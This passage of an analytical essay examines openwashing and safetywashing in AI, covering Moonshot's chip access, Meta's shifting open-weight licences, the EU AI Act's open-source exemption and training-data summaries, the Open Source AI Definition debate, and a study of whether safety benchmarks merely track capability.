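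But Moonshot doesn't seem to have done it with its own resources. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that the US government says the company bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, described a deal for 32 servers with banned chips, based on documents that Bloomberg obtained and Moonshot disputes.

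A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. That week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the company expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing.

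If these reports are right, they support the main point about compute, that publishing weights gives nobody the means to train the next model. Widder and colleagues concentrated on technology companies, but the reports suggest that the US government also holds power, because it can cut off the supply of compute even when a data centre operator is willing to sell it.

Open-weight developers can rely on closed competitors for training material as well as on foreign suppliers for chips. Some developers train their models on the answers of more capable ones, a practice called distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block. One of The Business Times' sources said that these safeguards had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Such delays don't affect models that are already out, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running and adapting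 it, whatever happens to Moonshot's access to chips.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta's release policy has changed repeatedly since 2023, which makes it a good test of the claim about motives. After the first LLaMA leaked, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, but under its own licence and without the training data. Meta promoted open models for years, but pulled back in the year or so before August 2026, after the Llama models had disappointed Silicon Valley, according to Griffin and Wagner (2026) in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*.

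Meta changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Its licence is permissive, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October under stricter terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

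Meta's terms thus get tighter as its models get more capable. Meta may be giving away only what it can't easily sell, or it may worry about releasing its most powerful systems. It does say that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, but the sequence of releases fits both explanations.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" is safe. He wants individuals to direct very capable AI for themselves. Yet much of the access he promises would come through Meta's services, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those willing to pay for more compute. An auction may well allocate scarce compute efficiently, but Meta would still own the compute.

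Zuckerberg also asked for policies that would help Meta. ABC News notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with its rivals, and that he defended distillation as learning from what anyone can observe. A company that is behind gains more from being free to distill other companies' models than the leader does.

All this fits the claim of Widder and colleagues that large companies embrace openness when it suits them, though the releases may still be useful to others. The headline of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) similarly endorsed open, decentralized AI but called Zuckerberg the last person to trust with it. Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a small firm with enough money can use it without a cloud contract. But the firm can't count on a successor, because Meta has already changed its mind about open releases twice and nothing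 obliges it to publish the next set of weights.

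## Law, definitions and release norms: how the charge is used, and how safetywashing compares

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has excused developers from some documentation requirements if they release a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) under a free and open source licence. A developer that overstates how open its model is could therefore face lighter regulation.

### The warning about the draft law

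Companies argued for this relief while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In 2023 Widder and colleagues described active lobbying for broad exemptions, citing the chief executive of GitHub (which Microsoft owns), Google and a software trade association. They wrote their paper because they noticed that the loudest demands came from the large companies that open AI would, in theory, challenge. But that July GitHub also published a joint paper on supporting open source in the Act with Creative Commons, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION and the advocacy group Open Future. Several of these are non-profits, so asking for an exemption is poor evidence of openwashing by itself.

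Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that the February 2024 draft of the EU AI Act would make open source status highly attractive, because it exempted open source models from some of the most onerous documentation requirements. They also expected lobbyists to focus on the template for a public summary of training data, which the draft left to a future AI Office to design. They asked what would stop a company from putting an approved licence on its weights, keeping the rest secret and still getting the benefits of open source status. They compared this to fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots effort to get farmers better terms. Multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted the label within a decade and, according to sociological research the two cite, diluted its standards.

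### What the final Act exempts

Under the final text, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces, a developer qualifies if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish training data or training code, so a company can do what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared. It gains less than they suggested, though. The European Commission's *General FAQ* divides the duties as follows:

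| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
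| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption waives documents meant for regulators and business customers. The public learns about training data mainly from the summary, which every developer must publish. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that this is because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it complied with copyright law. Critics of openwashing had been making the same point.

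The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³, a hundredth of that. The exemption therefore helps developers of small and medium-sized models most, and gives a large company no benefit for a flagship model above the upper threshold.

In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) also took a fairly strict view of licences. A licence fails if it limits users to research or non-commercial work, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence would fail for the last reason. A model also doesn't qualify if its developer charges for commercial use while giving academics free access, or hosts it only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data from people who download a model counts as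 payment too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Definition in one respect, because it accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, while the definition allows none. So a model with a responsible-use licence, such as BloomZ, might count as open source for the Commission but not for the Open Source Initiative. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

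### Whether the warning came true

The European Commission published its template for data summaries in July 2025, in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of data collected, according to the news site PYMNTS. Small firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out a larger gap. If a developer gets a private dataset from a third party and the rightsholders have not licensed it commercially, the developer must name it only if its use is already public knowledge, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges where the group had proposed precise figures, and says major developers weren't meeting even this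 standard.

The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received questions. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. None of this early reporting mentions a dispute over who qualifies for the open source exemption.

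The best evidence on the summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group reported that summaries were very hard to find and mostly vague. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl without saying which version, and none listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models that seemed to need one and lacked it. One of the 46 was GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. (One of the researchers, Dick Blankvoort, has also written for the European Open Source AI Index, so the two projects aren't entirely independent.)

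Models with open weights did not always get better grades than closed ones. Apertus, the public Swiss model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model, got a C and a D+, the same grades as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.

The warning of 2024 was about half right. A company can publish weights under an approved licence, say little about its data and still get the exemption. The template for the data summary is also weak enough to suit lobbyists, though that doesn't prove lobbying weakened it. But the exemption never covered the summary, it excludes the riskiest models, and the Commission rejected the kind of licence that had drawn the most complaints. Developers of closed models have written vague summaries too, which suggests that a company doesn't need to pose as open to avoid explaining its data.

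### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

While the EU finished the Act, the Open Source Initiative was writing its own Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which it published in October 2024. The definition requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. It also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also say where to get the public datasets and those available from third parties, even for a fee.

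Critics wanted the definition to require the data itself. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a 2024 thread on the Initiative's forum, a summary of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's paper included the warning that a definition vague on data "risks being toothless and vulnerable to open-washing". A developer can write a description that sounds thorough but leaves out anything embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell without the data. The EU summaries show how this can happen, since developers answered a legal demand for detail with phrases such as "may use". The OSAID requires much more than the EU template, but somebody still has to judge whether each description is complete.

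The Initiative accepts descriptions of training data mainly because developers can often legally train on data that they can't legally republish. For example, if open source AI had to include all its data, hospitals could never have an open source model trained on patients' records, however much else its makers disclosed. That requirement would also favour fields where data is free of privacy and copyright claims.

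The definition excluded the models that had drawn most of the complaints. When the Initiative tested it on existing systems, OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM, the model behind BloomZ, would probably have passed with a different licence. Here the Initiative disagrees with Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who think that licences like BLOOM's should count in favour of openness, or at least not against it.

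The other dispute is about whether openness has degrees. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that a single definition creates a "single pressure point" for corporate lobbyists, and that grading many parts separately is harder for them to target. The Initiative's side replied in the same thread that open source is binary, because a developer either grants people control over the technology or doesn't. It said that talking of degrees helps openwashers, who have always wanted partial credit. It also compared AI companies with Microsoft, which used its Shared Source programme in the early 2000s to try to gain some of the value of the open source name without granting its freedoms.

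Each side has found a weakness in the other's method, since a company can advertise a middling grade as "mostly open" and can lobby over where a pass mark is set. But the methods are compatible. The Initiative made this point in its reply, when it asked Liesenfeld and Dingemanse to add a final column to their table showing whether each system met the OSAID. A law needs a cut-off to determine whether a company owes regulators its documentation, while grades are more useful to someone choosing between two models that both fail.

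By September 2026 the Open Source Initiative was sorting models into closed, open-weight and open source. It said there was a clear case for open weights over closed models, but reserved the name "open source" for fuller releases. Its test for the label is still binary, though it now acknowledges that models that fail the test differ in value. The Initiative also contributed to the G7's *Vision on AI Openness*, according to *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), so it has been pressing its views on governments beyond the EU.

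### Openness and the safety of release

People who agree that a label is misleading may still disagree about whether the developer should release more. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 did much to make withholding a model respectable as a safety measure. That February, OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity and shutting out academics who could have studied the model. OpenAI released the full version in November, after reporting it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

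In 2023, Seger and colleagues applied the same caution to more capable models. They mention openwashing but argue that some future models may be too dangerous to open, at least initially, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. They recommend careful risk assessments and alternatives such as staged release or access for selected researchers.

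Liesenfeld and Dingemanse are far more suspicious. They say companies have "hand-waved" at safety to keep specifications secret, mostly to hide the harm their models already do and avoid legal trouble over training data. They are inferring this motive, as they do in their claims about vague data descriptions. They accept that some assessment should happen in private. For example, a dataset that may contain images of child sexual abuse should go to assessors before anyone considers publishing it. But they think a company that sells a finished product must still disclose what went into it.

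Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also believe that a model with disclosed data is safer because more people can check it. Widder and colleagues recall an earlier promise that many eyes on open source code would keep it free of vulnerabilities. The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the open source software that protected much of the web's traffic. The bug let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. It was in the public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, and only a handful of people, with very little funding, were maintaining the software. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not solve the problem of oversight. That seems right, although if the code had been secret, nobody outside OpenSSL could have found the bug by reading it.

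The opposite safety argument, that open release gives criminals and hostile states dangerous tools, can also serve commercial interests. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits if regulators restrict downloads of its free competitors, and a company that gives weights away benefits if regulators exempt open weights. These interests are a reason to check both arguments, but they don't refute either one.

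In August 2026, O'Brien, the Initiative's executive director, wrote that the US government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open-weight and open source AI. He argued that restrictions wouldn't make the models disappear, and would leave Americans less able to study and secure systems that the rest of the world kept using. He also argued that start-ups would suffer before the large laboratories did. This is a good objection to blocking models that are already public, including Chinese ones. It's weaker against limits on future American releases, since nobody can download a model before it's published.

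Scores of businesses, including Microsoft, publicly supported open weights. Microsoft, Google and GitHub also sponsor the Initiative, so companies with a stake in the outcome help to fund it, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. O'Brien defended open weights and open source AI together, and a month later the Initiative published its article explaining why they differ. The distinction matters a lot for labels but very little for misuse, because misusing a model requires the weights but usually not the training data.

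### Safetywashing

Companies can also claim more credit for safety than they have earned. In his essay *Safetywashing*, Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the word for misleadingly presenting oneself or one's projects as more helpful to AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) than they are. He modeled the term on greenwashing, citing the oil company Chevron, which kept a small butterfly preserve and spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl allowed that greenwashing often does some real good and that some people involved sincerely care. He expected the temptation to safetywash to grow as alignment attracted more money and attention.

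Lizka Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, warned readers not to assume that an AI company takes safety seriously enough just because it talks about it. A company with a reputation for caution can attract employees and money from people who worry about AI, and those people may end up speeding up the work they fear. Neither essay offers a test for whether a company deserves the credit it gets, so readers have to judge its conduct as a whole.

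In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined whether standard safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. After standardizing the scores, they used principal component analysis to find the single combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's position on that combination became its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on capability, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

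Scores on many safety tests largely rose with capability. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, had a correlation with capability of about 0.8, as did ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could therefore train a bigger model, watch these scores rise and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. Measures of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had weak or negative correlations with capability. More capable models scored clearly higher on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which a safe model should score low.

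The choice of measure could change the result even for a single property, such as calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration rose almost in step with capability when measured by the Brier score, a common formula, because that formula also rewards correct answers. It had little relation to capability when measured by a formula that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

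Ren and colleagues recommend safety tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability. That makes sense for deciding which research deserves credit as safety research, but a high correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety improvement is fake. A model that gives fewer false medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for patients.

Openwashing is easier to check than safetywashing, because auditors who disagree about a model's total openness score can still agree that its training data is missing. Safety has no comparable list of components to check. It depends on what a system will do in untested situations, and people disagree about which harms to count. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare openwashing with "audit-washing", in which an audit without clear standards gives false assurance. Safety claims are more exposed to this problem than openness claims because their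 standards are less settled.

Charges of openwashing and safetywashing can both arise when a company withholds a model and cites safety. Critics may see the safety claim as an excuse for secrecy, or suspect that the company wants credit for caution when it is protecting its sales. If the company releases the model, it may instead be accused of using openness to excuse carelessness. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it kept GPT-4's details secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each had mattered.

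What a company withholds can suggest whether it is motivated by fear of misuse. The danger of misuse comes mainly from the weights, while outside scrutiny depends heavily on documentation and information about data. A company that fears misuse would therefore probably withhold its weights and explain its data, at least to auditors under confidentiality. Many releases accused of openwashing instead let anyone download the weights but describe the data only vaguely, as coming from "publicly available sources". Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for that choice, which could instead reflect concerns about copyright or competition.
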